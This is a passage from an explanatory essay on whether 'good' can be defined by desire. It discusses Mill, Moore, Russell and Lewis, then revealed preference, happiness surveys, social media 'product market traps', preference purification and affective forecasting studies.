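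2. The way things appear is normally defeasible evidence of how they are.
3. So if we desire a thing, we have defeasible evidence that it is desirable.

Evidence is defeasible if further evidence can outweigh or cancel it. A tomato's looking red is evidence that it is red, for example, but learning that a red lamp is shining on it can cancel that evidence. Mill's first step is to infer that one's own happiness is desirable from the fact that one desires it.

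Philosophers call the opening premise "the guise of the good". Mill never states it, but Orsi finds it implied by Mill's claims that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact, and that thinking a thing pleasant is the same as thinking it desirable, leaving aside its consequences. In notes on a book by his father, James Mill, Mill added that a desire includes some push toward action, so it must be more than a pleasant thought. Orsi therefore attributes to him the more modest view that desiring a thing for its own sake always involves its appearing desirable.

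The appearance can conflict with the person's considered judgement. Mill thought that people sometimes choose a pleasure they themselves judge to be lower, and at that moment it must attract them more. Similarly, a straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

This premise is plausible for what Heathwood calls genuine attraction. It is much less plausible for desire in his behavioural sense, since Quinn's man with the radios sees nothing good about their being on. Mill discusses similar cases, including people at the edge of a precipice who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off. He attributes these impulses to a "fixed idea", which draws people toward something they fear or detest. Orsi argues that such impulses are not real desires. If he is right, they provide no evidence that jumping is desirable.

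The perceptual reading has the important advantage over the definitions discussed so far of allowing a desire to be completely misleading, just as appearances can be. A straight stick in water looks bent but isn't bent at all. When the father in Frankfurt's example suddenly wants to kill his son, someone who defines good by actual desires has to say that the killing is at least faintly good. Someone who treats desire as evidence can say that there is no good in it, either because the urge is a fixed idea and so isn't evidence, or because everything else the father knows defeats that evidence.

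Orsi sees a difficulty in the text, because Mill compares "desirable" with "visible", not with "red", and it is odd to say that a thing we see *appears visible*. Orsi answers that when we call a thing visible, we are saying that it is really there to be seen. On this reading, Mill is comparing the step from what looks real to what is real with the step from what looks valuable to what is valuable. This makes sense of the passage, though Mill could have expressed it much more clearly.

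Mill's argument also risks circularity. If people must already have the idea of goodness before anything can appear good to them, they can't get that idea from desire. Sayre-McCord says Mill has to suppose that desiring a thing is like seeing it as good but does not require the concept of good, much as a child presumably sees red before learning what red is.

Mill's claim that desire is the "sole" evidence of desirability is harder to defend. Orsi asks us to imagine that nobody minds when people destroy trees for fun. It seems strange that there could then be no evidence that destroying them is undesirable. The claim also weakens the comparison with sight. We can check how a thing looks by touching or measuring it, and people with normal eyesight mostly agree about colours. If desire is the only evidence of value, we can check a desire only against other desires, and people's desires differ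 greatly, as Hobbes observed.

These difficulties aside, this defence saves Mill's argument by giving up the definition. If my desire for a thing is evidence that it is desirable, then its being desirable is a separate fact from my desiring it, just as the tomato's being red is a separate fact from its looking red to me. Sobel required a proper desire theory to hold that the desire makes the thing good, but on this defence the desire only indicates that it is good. So naturalists who like desires because they are less mysterious than values would still have to explain what values are. They could still say where the *concept* of value comes from, since Sayre-McCord's Mill holds that we get it from our capacity to desire, as we get the concept of colour from our capacity to see.

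### Desire at the end of a chain of reasons

Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, reads Mill's first step in a way that keeps the definition. He takes Mill to be an instrumentalist, someone who believes that all practical reasoning consists in finding means to ends. Suppose a woman takes a bus to a clinic to get treatment, and wants the treatment so that she will be free of pain. She can explain why she wants each thing by mentioning the next, until we ask why she wants to be free of pain, and then she has no further reason to give. An instrumentalist thinks there is none to find, so at the end of the chain "desirable" can only mean "desired".

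Read this way, Mill's first step is valid but tautological, because its conclusion only restates the premise that people desire happiness. Millgram doesn't think this would have embarrassed Mill, who held in his *System of Logic* that a deductively valid argument never establishes anything new, because its premises already contain its conclusion.

This defence gives up any support the argument might have given its conclusion. Moore could agree that happiness is "desirable" if this only means that people desire it, and he would then ask whether it is good. We also could not criticise a desire for something for its own sake. Rawls's man who counts blades of grass wants his tally for its own sake, so the tally would be desirable.

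Mill does criticise such desires. He thinks that people who have experienced two pleasures are the best judges of which is better, so he is willing to correct the preferences of people who know only one. Millgram argues that an instrumentalist has no right to do this. Reasoning about means can show the woman a quicker way to the clinic, but it can't show why the preferences of someone more experienced should replace her own. He concludes that instrumentalism makes Mill's position incoherent.

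Dale Miller, in *On Millgram on Mill* (2004), replies that Mill was not an instrumentalist. A passage that Macleod discusses supports Miller. In it, Mill grants that a person who recommends some conduct is, in a broad sense, stating a fact, namely that the conduct excites the speaker's approval. But he adds that this "does not go to the bottom of the matter". Mill would have had no reason to add this if he thought that value claims simply reported people's desires.

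The evidence reading therefore seems closer to what Mill meant, but it helps less if one wants to define "good" by desire. That definition requires "desired" and "desirable" to be the same thing, while Mill's argument gives a reason to believe that something is desirable only if they are different.

### Moore's case against every definition of "good"

Moore has a more general argument, which does not depend on anything Mill said. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he first explains what he means by a definition. He accepts that a speaker can announce how he will use "good", and that a dictionary writer can find out how most people use it. But he denies that anyone can analyse goodness itself, as one can analyse a horse into its legs, head, heart and liver and how these fit together. He thinks goodness is simple in the way yellow is, and you can't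 explain what yellow is to someone who has never seen it.

Moore calls the mistake of identifying goodness with some other property that all good things have the "naturalistic fallacy". All yellow things may produce a certain vibration in the light, but the vibration isn't what we see when we see yellow. Likewise, Moore says that even if people desire all good things, goodness is not the same as being desired. He allows that one thing, such as pleasure, may be the only good, so his argument doesn't rule out the claim that satisfied desires are in fact what benefit people.

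Moore argues for this in two ways, which Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, thinks readers have often confused. Pigden calls one the Barren Tautology Argument. Suppose someone tells you to pursue what you desire because what you desire is good. If "good" means "desired", they have told you only that what you desire is what you desire, which gives you no reason to act. A definition can't both make a principle true by the meanings of its words and give people a reason to act on it.

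Moore adds that such a definition would make it impossible to argue about ethics. Suppose one philosopher says that good is pleasure, and another says that good is what people desire. The second tries to win by showing that people desire things other than pleasure. The first can accept this as a fact about psychology without changing his mind about what good is. Moore compares them to two people arguing about what a triangle is, when one defines it as a circle and the other as a straight line.

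This argument works against people who want their definition to tell us what to pursue but, as Pigden points out, not against people who define "good" for some other purpose. Perry probably escapes it, since he wanted a concept for describing courts, churches and markets, not a reason to satisfy every interest. Another philosopher, a friend of Moore's, also escapes it.

### "What we desire to desire"

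In 1897 Bertrand Russell read a paper called "Is Ethics a Branch of Empirical Psychology?" to the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge. He suggested that morality rests on the contrast between the desires we desire to have and those we dislike having. If "good" means "what we desire to desire", then ethics is a branch of empirical psychology, because we find out what is good by finding out a fact about our own minds.

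The proposal looks promising for the case of the unwilling addict, who desires heroin but does not desire to desire it. It also explains why people are usually moved by the thought that a thing is good. If I think a thing is good, I think that I want to want it, and if I do want it, I will pursue it. According to Pigden, the definition was meant to explain this motivation. Russell wasn't urging anyone to pursue what they desire to desire, so it doesn't matter to him that "What we desire to desire is good" would be a tautology.

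Moore discusses this definition in section 13 of his book without saying whose it was. He was so careful about the society's secrecy that he worried about mentioning its business on a postcard. Pigden suspects that Moore invented his other argument, the Open Question Argument, because the tautology argument did not work against Russell's definition. The dates give this some support, since the tautology argument appears in a draft Moore finished in 1898 and he wrote section 13 later. But Russell had read his paper before Moore wrote that draft, so it is unclear why Moore still used the tautology argument there. Pigden replies that Moore may have taken some time to see the problem, and he offers the whole story as speculation.

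Moore asks us to suppose that we desire to desire some thing, A. We can still ask, "Is it good to desire to desire A?" Everyone understands this question, and in asking it we seem to want the same kind of information about our desire that we want about A when we ask "Is A good?" But if "good" meant "what we desire to desire", the first question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?" Moore is surely right that nobody has anything so complicated in mind. He accepts that everything we desire to desire may be good, but he argues that we can understand someone who doubts this, whereas we could not understand someone who doubted that good things are good.

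Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving shows that it can be reasonable to doubt whether being desired makes a thing desirable. The doctor wants to desire the drug, but it would be very odd to conclude that the drug is good.

Pigden sets out the full argument, which is meant to cover any definition in terms of observable facts. With Russell's definition filled in, it goes like this:

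1. "Is what we desire to desire good?" is an open question, meaning that understanding the words is not enough to tell you that the answer is yes.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. The meaning of a word like "good" is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.
4. So "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire". (From 1 and 2.)
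5. So goodness is not the property of being something we desire to desire. (From 3 and 4.)

"Are bachelors unmarried?" is not an open question, because anyone who has to investigate it hasn't understood the word "bachelor". The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusions has to reject a premise.

### Water, H2O and definitions that nobody notices

Philosophers began to reject the premise about properties around 1970, when Bob Durrant pointed out that Moore needed it and that it was doubtful. "Is water H2O?" is an open question for a child who knows what water is, even though water is H2O. So the argument cannot use a claim about the word "good" to establish a claim about goodness. The same reply applies to Moore's own example. "Yellow" doesn't mean "reflects such-and-such light", but many philosophers would say that the yellow of a lemon just is some feature of its surface.

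The conclusion about the word depends on the premise that speakers can always recognise when two expressions have the same meaning. This premise had an unwelcome consequence for Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts. If his analysis of a concept is correct, it has the same meaning as the original word, so every competent speaker can already see this and learns nothing from him. If he tells them something they could not already see, the premise implies that his analysis is wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. The obvious solution is to admit that people can use a word correctly without being able to recognise a correct account of its meaning. Most people, for example, use "cause" every day but would not know whether to accept a philosopher's definition of it.

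Once philosophers had admitted this, they could propose Russell's definition again. The American philosopher David Lewis did so in 1989, defining value as what we are disposed to desire to desire under ideal conditions. He is said to have opened his lecture by joking, "I am the person Moore warned you against." Pigden shows that the person was really Russell, whom Moore had long since converted to the view that goodness is indefinable.

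### Proposing a new meaning

Reforming definitions, such as Perry's and, later, Richard Brandt's, avoid the argument in a different way. Their defenders can agree that "Is what people desire good?" is an open question in ordinary English, because they are proposing that we use "good" in a way that closes it. Moore says he doesn't mean to deny that "good" has definitions of this sort, but he thinks they are unimportant, since someone could just as well announce that by "good" he will mean what other people call a table.

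This is unfair to a reformer who has good reasons for the change, and Perry demanded that a definition pass three tests. But if people were wondering whether their desires were worth satisfying, the reformer can't answer them by saying that desired things are good, because he has changed the subject by redefining the word. Moore predicted that people with a definition of "good" would be tempted to cut their opponents short in this way, by saying that the meaning of the word decides the matter.

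A reformer also has to show that we can manage without the word's old meaning. We use "good" and "desirable" partly to question our desires, as when someone says, "I want to marry him, but would it be a good thing?" If "good" comes to mean "desired by me", she will need another expression for her question, such as "worth wanting", and then we can ask what *that* means. Perry could reply that she is asking how one desire fits with her others, and that his definition lets her ask this more clearly. He would be right about many everyday questions, but wrong about someone who has considered how all her desires fit together and still wonders whether they are worth having.

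### What is left of the open question

Pigden thinks that the argument about words survives in a weaker form. Speakers may not always recognise when two expressions have the same meaning, but if some competent speakers find it evident that a thing could be what we desire to desire and not be good, that is evidence, though not proof, that "good" and "what we desire to desire" differ in meaning. He borrows the structure from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that "Shakespeare" can't mean "the author of *Hamlet*", because then "Shakespeare, if he existed, wrote *Hamlet*" would be true by definition.

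To show that the doubt is coherent, Pigden cites Martin Luther, who would have thought it ridiculous to treat the desires of fallen human beings as a guide to what is good. He also cites the king in *Gulliver's Travels* who decides that Gulliver's countrymen are odious vermin. Neither seems to be contradicting himself. Lewis thought that such intuitions were superficial and would collapse if someone tried to specify what bad thing ideal people would desire to desire, or what good thing they would reject. Pigden takes his example from science fiction, where aliens watch human beings spread through the galaxy, wrecking every planet they reach. It is at least conceivable that our extinction would be good from the point of view of the universe, and even ideal human beings would not desire to desire it.

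This is some evidence against Lewis's definition, but it concerns what is good without qualification. Nobody has to think that our extinction would be good *for us*. A definition of what is good for a person needs a separate test, because Pigden's revised argument, unlike Moore's original, applies to only one definition at a time.

The simplest such definition, that "good for me" means "desired by me", does badly on this test even in ordinary cases. A smoker can want cigarettes and sensibly deny that they are good for her. A defender could say she means only that they are bad for her on balance. Some smokers do mean that, but the denial would still make sense from one who thought cigarettes did her no good at all. The definition is therefore very probably false as an account of what the words mean.

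People can doubt the claim about properties without refuting it, just as doubts about chemistry don't show that water isn't H2O. An actual case in which someone desires a thing that is in no way good for them would refute it, but Heathwood's accounting shows that such cases are harder to find than they look. Even if nobody finds one, defenders of the claim still need positive evidence for it. Chemists established that water is H2O by showing that its composition explains what people already knew about it, such as what an electric current splits it into. A naturalist who believes that being good for someone is the same as being desired by them must similarly show that people's desires explain why illness, loneliness and disappointed ambitions are bad for them. That would require a way of finding out what people desire that doesn't already rely on our opinions about what is good for them.

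## Finding out what people desire: choices, statements and second thoughts

Economists have long learned what people desire by watching what they choose, without first deciding what is good for them. If a man can afford either a bicycle or a television and buys the bicycle, they infer that he preferred it. This method, called revealed preference, doesn't require people to describe their desires accurately, and people have little reason to pretend because they have to pay for what they choose.

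A choice shows what someone wants only if we also know what they believe. If we assumed that the man who ate the cherry pie knew about his allergy, we would have to conclude that he wanted the pie more than he minded being ill, which may be false. Choices also show only what people want in what Heathwood calls the behavioural sense, so we can't tell from them whether what a person chose attracts them.

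In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish two ways of understanding revealed preference. Some economists think that choices matter because they reveal a person's true objectives. Others think that choices are a guide to welfare simply because they are choices, and that "preference" is only a convenient summary of them. Anyone who defines good by desire has to treat choices as evidence of desires. Otherwise the definition becomes "good is what people choose", which would make the drug good for Frankfurt's unwilling addict because he chooses it.

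On either understanding, the method works only if people choose consistently, but their choices often change with which option is the default, what order the options come in, or what number they have just seen. Bernheim and Rangel call such features of a situation "ancillary conditions", and they call the resulting change a choice reversal. If two forms offer a woman the same two options, and she picks one option on the first form and the other on the second, revealed preference implies that she prefers each option to the other.

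We could remove the contradiction by treating soup at the top of a menu as a different option from soup at the bottom. But if we did this with every feature of every situation, no option would occur twice, and we could infer nothing from a person's choices about any other situation. To decide which features belong to an option, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else chose for the person. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for her, so its colour belongs to the option. The order in which she reads a list of options affects only her choosing, so it is an ancillary condition.

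### A criterion for people who choose inconsistently

Bernheim and Rangel then keep whatever is consistent in a person's choices. Let X be the set of available options, d the ancillary condition, and C(X, d) the options the person is willing to choose from X under that condition. They define a relation P* as follows:

x P* y if and only if, for every situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

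In other words, x is better than y for someone who never chooses y when x is available. The person doesn't have to choose x every time, since they may like a third option more.

Suppose an employee can put part of her pay into a cheap pension, put it into a pension that is identical except for its higher fees, or take the money now. Her employer uses two versions of the form. Both give the same facts, but one opens with a photograph of a contented retired couple and the other with a photograph of a beach holiday. She would choose as follows:

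| Options on the form | Retirement photograph | Holiday photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap pension or expensive pension | Cheap pension | Cheap pension |
| Cheap pension or pay | Cheap pension | Pay |
| Expensive pension or pay | Expensive pension | Pay |
| All three | Cheap pension | Pay |

She never takes the expensive pension when she could have the cheap one, so the cheap one is better for her. But when the cheap pension and the pay are both available, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, so the criterion ranks neither higher. Her employer learns that he should drop the expensive pension, but not whether he should encourage her to save, which is probably what he wanted to know.

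The criterion ranks neither the pension nor the pay first, which is different from finding them equally good for her. If they were equally good, adding ten dollars to the pay would make it better than the pension. But even with the extra ten dollars, she would probably still choose the pension after seeing the retired couple, so the criterion would still rank neither first.

P* has the useful property that its rankings never form a circle. Suppose A is better than B for someone, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If all three are on offer, the person has to choose one of them. But whichever they choose, one of the other two is ranked above it, which means they never choose the lower-ranked option when the higher-ranked one is available. So at least one of the three rankings must be false.

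Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks more pairs of options than any other relation that never overrules a choice. If we count all of a person's choices, P* never ranks what they chose below something else they could have had, so it can't identify a bad choice by itself. For example, suppose a man picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Strawberry may be best for him and the long shelf may have overwhelmed him, or he may be better off with nothing. Bernheim and Rangel accept that his choices support both judgements.

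The more irrelevant features change people's choices, the more often the criterion gives no ranking. Suppose a woman will pay up to $30 for a bottle of wine if she has just seen a high number, but only up to $10 if she has just seen a low one. By the criterion, the bottle is better for her than the money at $5, and the money is better at $40. There is no ranking only for prices between $10 and $30. If the numbers moved her limit only from $19 to $21, an economist could safely ignore them.

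Changes of mind over time are harder to ignore. On Monday a man decides to skip dessert on Friday, but on Friday he orders it. Some people would disregard Friday's choice because temptation produced it. Others would disregard Monday's because he can properly appreciate a dessert only when it is in front of him. Bernheim and Rangel point out that we can't tell from his choices which of these people is right.

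### What people would choose and what they think would make them happier

Since choices leave some questions open, we might ask people directly what they want. Economists increasingly do something like this with surveys of happiness and life satisfaction. Many economists assume that people choose whatever they think will make them happiest, but sometimes predict badly. If so, people's reports of how happy they are would show what they would have chosen if they had predicted well.

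Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose what they think will make them happiest. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. One of their 13 scenarios offers a choice between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and one that pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. Most respondents said both which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

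Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they disagreed, it was usually in the same direction. Among the Denver patients, 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1% gave the reverse answers. If carelessness were the only cause, we would expect the mismatches to be more evenly divided. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time, friends or a visit home, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

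The answers agreed least about important decisions. When the students had to choose between following their interests and taking up a more practical career, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests but would choose the practical career, and 3% thought the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% gave mismatched answers. (These figures leave out students who thought they would be equally happy either way.)

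The students also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life. Their own happiness predicted their choices much better than any of these, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status also helped to predict them. So one explanation of the mismatches is that people want things besides their own happiness. Another is that they choose badly. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any mismatches in their own answers, only 7% called them a mistake, although 23% expected to regret them. This favours the first explanation, but not decisively, because people who overvalue money may not realise it.

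In some of the surveys, the researchers also asked, "which would you want yourself to choose?" This is close to asking about what Frankfurt called second-order volitions, or wanting to act on particular desires. In 28% of cases, people's answers differed from what they thought they would choose. So even in calm, hypothetical decisions about jobs and flights home, people seem fairly often to want to choose differently than they expect to. But weakness of will doesn't explain why they choose things other than happiness. Purpose and the other aspects still mattered when the researchers excluded these cases, and when they replaced people's expected choices with what people wanted themselves to choose.

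All of these choices were hypothetical, and people might act differently if they had a real job offer. Asking one person both questions may also exaggerate the difference, by suggesting that the answers ought to differ. When the researchers asked each person only one of the questions, the average gap in the share favouring an option fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

### Paying people to leave social media

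Experiments with social media, which use real money, show an even larger disagreement. In an earlier study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) offered people money to deactivate their Facebook accounts. The median participant valued Facebook at $100, but the researchers also found evidence that using it can lower people's well-being. The participants may have mispredicted how they would feel without Facebook, or, like the students who chose the practical career, they may have wanted something from it other than feeling good.

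Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, suspected that such studies leave out an important alternative, in which everyone leaves the platform. A person who takes the money leaves while everyone else stays, so their choice shows how much they want to be on the platform given that others are on it, but not whether they are glad it exists.

In 2023 the researchers put both questions to American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each user how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer then generated an offer. If a selected student had asked for less than the offer, they would receive the full offer and have to leave the platform. If they had asked for more, they would receive nothing and stay. Students therefore had no reason to ask for more than they needed,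 since that couldn't raise the offer and might lose them a deal they would have liked.

The researchers then described a larger study, in which they would ask all the participating students at a university to leave. Finally, they asked users to choose between everyone's leaving, themselves included, and everyone's staying. If a student preferred that everyone leave, the researchers found out how much money the student would give up to bring this about. The average answers were:

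| Four-week arrangement | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| You leave and the others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| You leave after the others have been offered money to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students leave, including you | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users preferred that everyone leave, even without payment. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would rather nobody had.

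These answers fit a consistent ranking, though they look contradictory. The average TikTok user most prefers that nobody on campus use TikTok, next that everybody use it, and least that everybody use it except her. Being on TikTok with the others is worth $55 more to her than being the only one off it, and $24 less than having nobody on it. Being the only one off it is therefore about $79 worse for her than having nobody on it. Students who didn't use TikTok were already in roughly the position of being left out, and on average they would have paid $65 for the others to leave.

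The employee with two pension forms had no consistent preferences for her choices to reveal. The TikTok users do, but their everyday choices reveal only some of them, because each user can delete only their own account. Someone who watched them scroll for hours would be right that they prefer being on TikTok to being left out, but might also wrongly conclude that they are glad it was invented.

To test whether students simply liked the idea of making everyone give up an app, the researchers ran the same experiment on 272 users of map and navigation apps. On average, these users would have needed a substantial payment to make everyone stop using the apps. Social media users' own explanations also support the idea of a trap. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked people why they kept using a platform they wanted deactivated for everyone. Fear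 of missing out was the main reason for 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users.

The evidence is weaker for Instagram. The median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to accept everyone leaving, so the average of minus $6 reflects strong feelings in a minority. The samples are also selective, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The researchers also never recruited enough students for a mass deactivation, though participants in the Instagram experiment had, on average, thought there was a 45% chance of one happening.

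Even within this experiment, the measures conflict. Users would pay more to have everyone leave TikTok than to have everyone leave Instagram. But when the researchers asked users whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes and only 33% of TikTok users did. Someone could consistently want a month without an app on one campus but not a world without it, or the reverse. But a researcher who had asked only one of these questions would probably have reported the answer as what users "really" want.

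A later experiment found a similar effect on people's demand for other apps. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared how much people valued other social apps if they alone left TikTok and if all its users left together, as they would under the proposed American ban. People valued the other apps substantially more when everyone left. How much someone wants one app can therefore depend on whether other people use another.

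### Removing the mistakes

Many behavioural economists think we can resolve the remaining conflicts by correcting people's errors. They treat a departure from consistent choice as a mistake, and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. Critics call this preference purification. Bernheim and Rangel allow a cautious version, in which analysts may leave out choices made in situations that confused or manipulated the person. P* may then rank options that it could not rank before. They ask analysts to state their reasons for leaving a choice out and, where possible, to base them on objective criteria.

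Purification works well when there is a definite mistake to correct. Suppose our employee had chosen the expensive pension because she misread its 1% fee as 0.1%. We could show her the correct figure and she would switch. We would not need our own view about whether pensions are good for people.

But correcting errors doesn't help with the two photographs, because she hasn't misread anything or miscalculated. One picture makes her think about old age and the other about a holiday, and both are reasonable things to care about. With unlimited attention and perfect logic, she could think about both at once and would have to stop giving different answers to the same question, but she couldn't work out from logic alone which answer to keep.

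In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that purification relies on a picture of human beings that psychology doesn't support, in which each of us contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. If that were true, removing the distortions would reveal those preferences. But the same psychological processes that make the employee respond to a photograph presumably also make her care about holidays and old age, so removing all of them might leave her with no preferences.

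The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended this kind of welfare economics against the criticism, though he does not fully endorse it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that he too had implicitly assumed an inner rational agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers purifiers a way to avoid that assumption. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences are structurally rational ones, consistency can be a standard that we apply to the employee's preferences without supposing that she has a flawless reasoner inside her.

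This answers the charge that purification invents a hidden person, but it may not make purification an empirical method. The employee could become consistent by always choosing the pension or by always choosing the pay, and either would satisfy the standard. Perhaps her other attitudes favour one of them. If she has often told her sister that she is terrified of being poor in old age, an economist who knew this could make a reasonable case for the pension. But if her other attitudes are as divided as her choices, anyone who says that she "truly" prefers to save is probably relying on their own opinion that saving is wise. The objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* is hardest to answer in cases like this, where we can't find a mistake that would explain the inconsistency.

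### When the measures disagree

A philosopher who defines good as what people desire could pick one measure, such as choice, and let "desire" mean whatever it measures. This would give clear answers in most cases. But in more than a quarter of the cases that Benjamin and colleagues studied, what people would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose. The philosopher would have to explain why good depends on the first and not the second. An obvious defence of a measure is that it favours better things, but this would bring in the opinions about what is good that the definition was supposed to replace.

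It seems more promising to treat desire as a state that causes people's choices, statements and feelings, each of which is fallible evidence of it. Doctors similarly diagnose an infection from a temperature, a blood test and the patient's complaints, and look for an explanation when these conflict. The allergic man's choice conflicts with his wish to stay well because of a false belief. The TikTok users' payments conflict because the questions offered them different alternatives. We can check both explanations without deciding whether cherry pie or TikTok is good for anyone, so "what people desire" can remain an empirical matter even when one measure of it is misleading.

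Sometimes, though, we may find no such explanation because there is no further fact to discover. The employee may have no settled preference between the pension and the pay until a form prompts her to have one. If "good for her" means "what she desires", neither is better for her, and a better survey would not change this. A defender of the definition can accept that, since most of us would not be surprised to learn that some questions about what is best for us have no answer.

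However, it would be odd to tell the employee this while she is holding the form and trying to decide. She would probably ignore it and try to imagine being seventy with and without the pension. She would then be relying on her ability to predict how she will feel in about forty years.

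## How well people foresee what satisfying a desire will be like

An employee who pictures herself at seventy, with and without a pension, is making an affective forecast, a prediction of how she would feel. If it is wrong, she may work for something that disappoints her or dread something she could have lived with happily. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson named this kind of mistake in their chapter *Miswanting*, first published in 2000. The English usage site World Wide Words, in its entry *Miswanting*, defines miswanting a thing as mistakenly believing that getting it will make you happy.

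Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2003) lists four things a forecaster has to get right: whether the feeling will be pleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People are usually right about whether a feeling will be pleasant and mostly right about which emotion it will be, though there are exceptions. In a 2001 study by Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance, most women who read about a job interview with sexually harassing questions predicted that they would feel angry. When an interviewer really asked women these questions, the main reaction was fear, and few reported anger.

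Most of the errors that psychologists have found concern how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert call the tendency to overestimate these the impact bias. So people who mispredict their feelings usually want a fairly good thing too much, or fear a fairly bad thing too much, rather than wanting something they end up hating. These errors still matter for a theory that defines good by desire, because most such theories give stronger desires more weight.

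### Breakups, tenure and an election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared how happy people predicted they would be after various events with how happy people reported being after such events. Both the predictions and the reports rated happiness "in general" on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Situation | Average prediction | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Up to six months into a relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
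| Up to two months after a breakup | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| First five years after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| First five years after being denied tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Six to ten years after getting tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Six to ten years after being denied tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| A month after one's candidate won | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| A month after one's candidate lost | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The figures on relationships come from 532 psychology students at the University of Texas. Those who had never been through a breakup expected one to make them much less happy, but students who had recently been through one were about as happy as those who never had. Single students accurately predicted how much happier a relationship would make them.

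The comparison between students has a weakness, because the predictions and the reports came from different people. Perhaps the students who had never been through a breakup stayed with their partners because they knew they would take it badly. Some of those who had been through one may have gladly ended the relationship themselves.

The researchers studied tenure decisions because hardly anyone wants to be denied tenure. They surveyed 33 assistant professors awaiting the decision, 47 people who had received tenure and 20 who had been denied it. The assistant professors predicted a gap of about 2.5 points between the two outcomes for the first five years. The gap reported by those who had faced the decision was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance with so few people. Only seven respondents had been denied tenure in the previous five years, so this famous result rests on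 very little data. The assistant professors' predictions for later years were fairly accurate, which accounts of the study tend to leave out.

In the election study, the researchers collected predictions and later reports from the same people. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's race, in which George W. Bush beat Ann Richards, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. No voter could decide the result, so Richards's supporters had not chosen to lose. They were much happier than they had expected to be.

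Gilbert and colleagues combined these three studies and found a moderate tendency to overestimate how long unhappiness would last (a correlation of about 0.4) and almost none to overestimate how long happiness would last (between 0.02 and 0.12). On this evidence, people predict their reactions to good outcomes better than their reactions to bad ones. The assistant professors were right that tenure is pleasant, and their mistake was mainly to overestimate how bad life would be without it, which could have led them to give up too much to get it.

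### Getting the house one wanted

A 2003 study of Harvard's housing lottery by Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert provides better evidence of disappointed hopes about where to live. Harvard randomly assigns first-year students to the houses where they will live for the rest of college, and students have strong opinions about which houses are desirable. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report in *Affective Forecasting* that students expected the assignment to have a large effect on how happy they would be a year later, but by then those in desirable and undesirable houses were almost equally happy. Because the assignment was random, we can't explain this by saying that the students who cared least ended up in the worst houses.

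The Harvard Crimson (2010) reported that when researchers asked first-year students what would matter most to their happiness in a house, they named social life, community and relationships with their roommates. But just before the lottery, they gave much more weight to the physical features of the buildings. So the students already knew what would make them happy, but they went wrong when they compared the houses because they were distracted by the features on which the houses differed most.

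Alois Stutzer and Reto Odermatt found a similar error among more than 800 Germans who were about to become home owners. In a long-running survey, people rated their current satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted what it would be in five years. According to the University of Basel, where both economists work, buying a home made people happier, but less than they had predicted. Because buyers did benefit, their error doesn't show that they should not have wanted a home, though some may have wanted one more than was reasonable at the price.

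### Why people overestimate the effect

One explanation is focalism, the tendency to think about a future event without considering what else will be going on. A football fan imagining the day after a victory pictures the victory but not the deadline at work or the car that needs repairing. Wilson and Gilbert report that fans made more moderate predictions after researchers asked them to think about what else they would be doing. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes a related mistake. When we ask ourselves how happy a blind person is, we tend to imagine the shock of *becoming* blind, even though the person has been blind for years.

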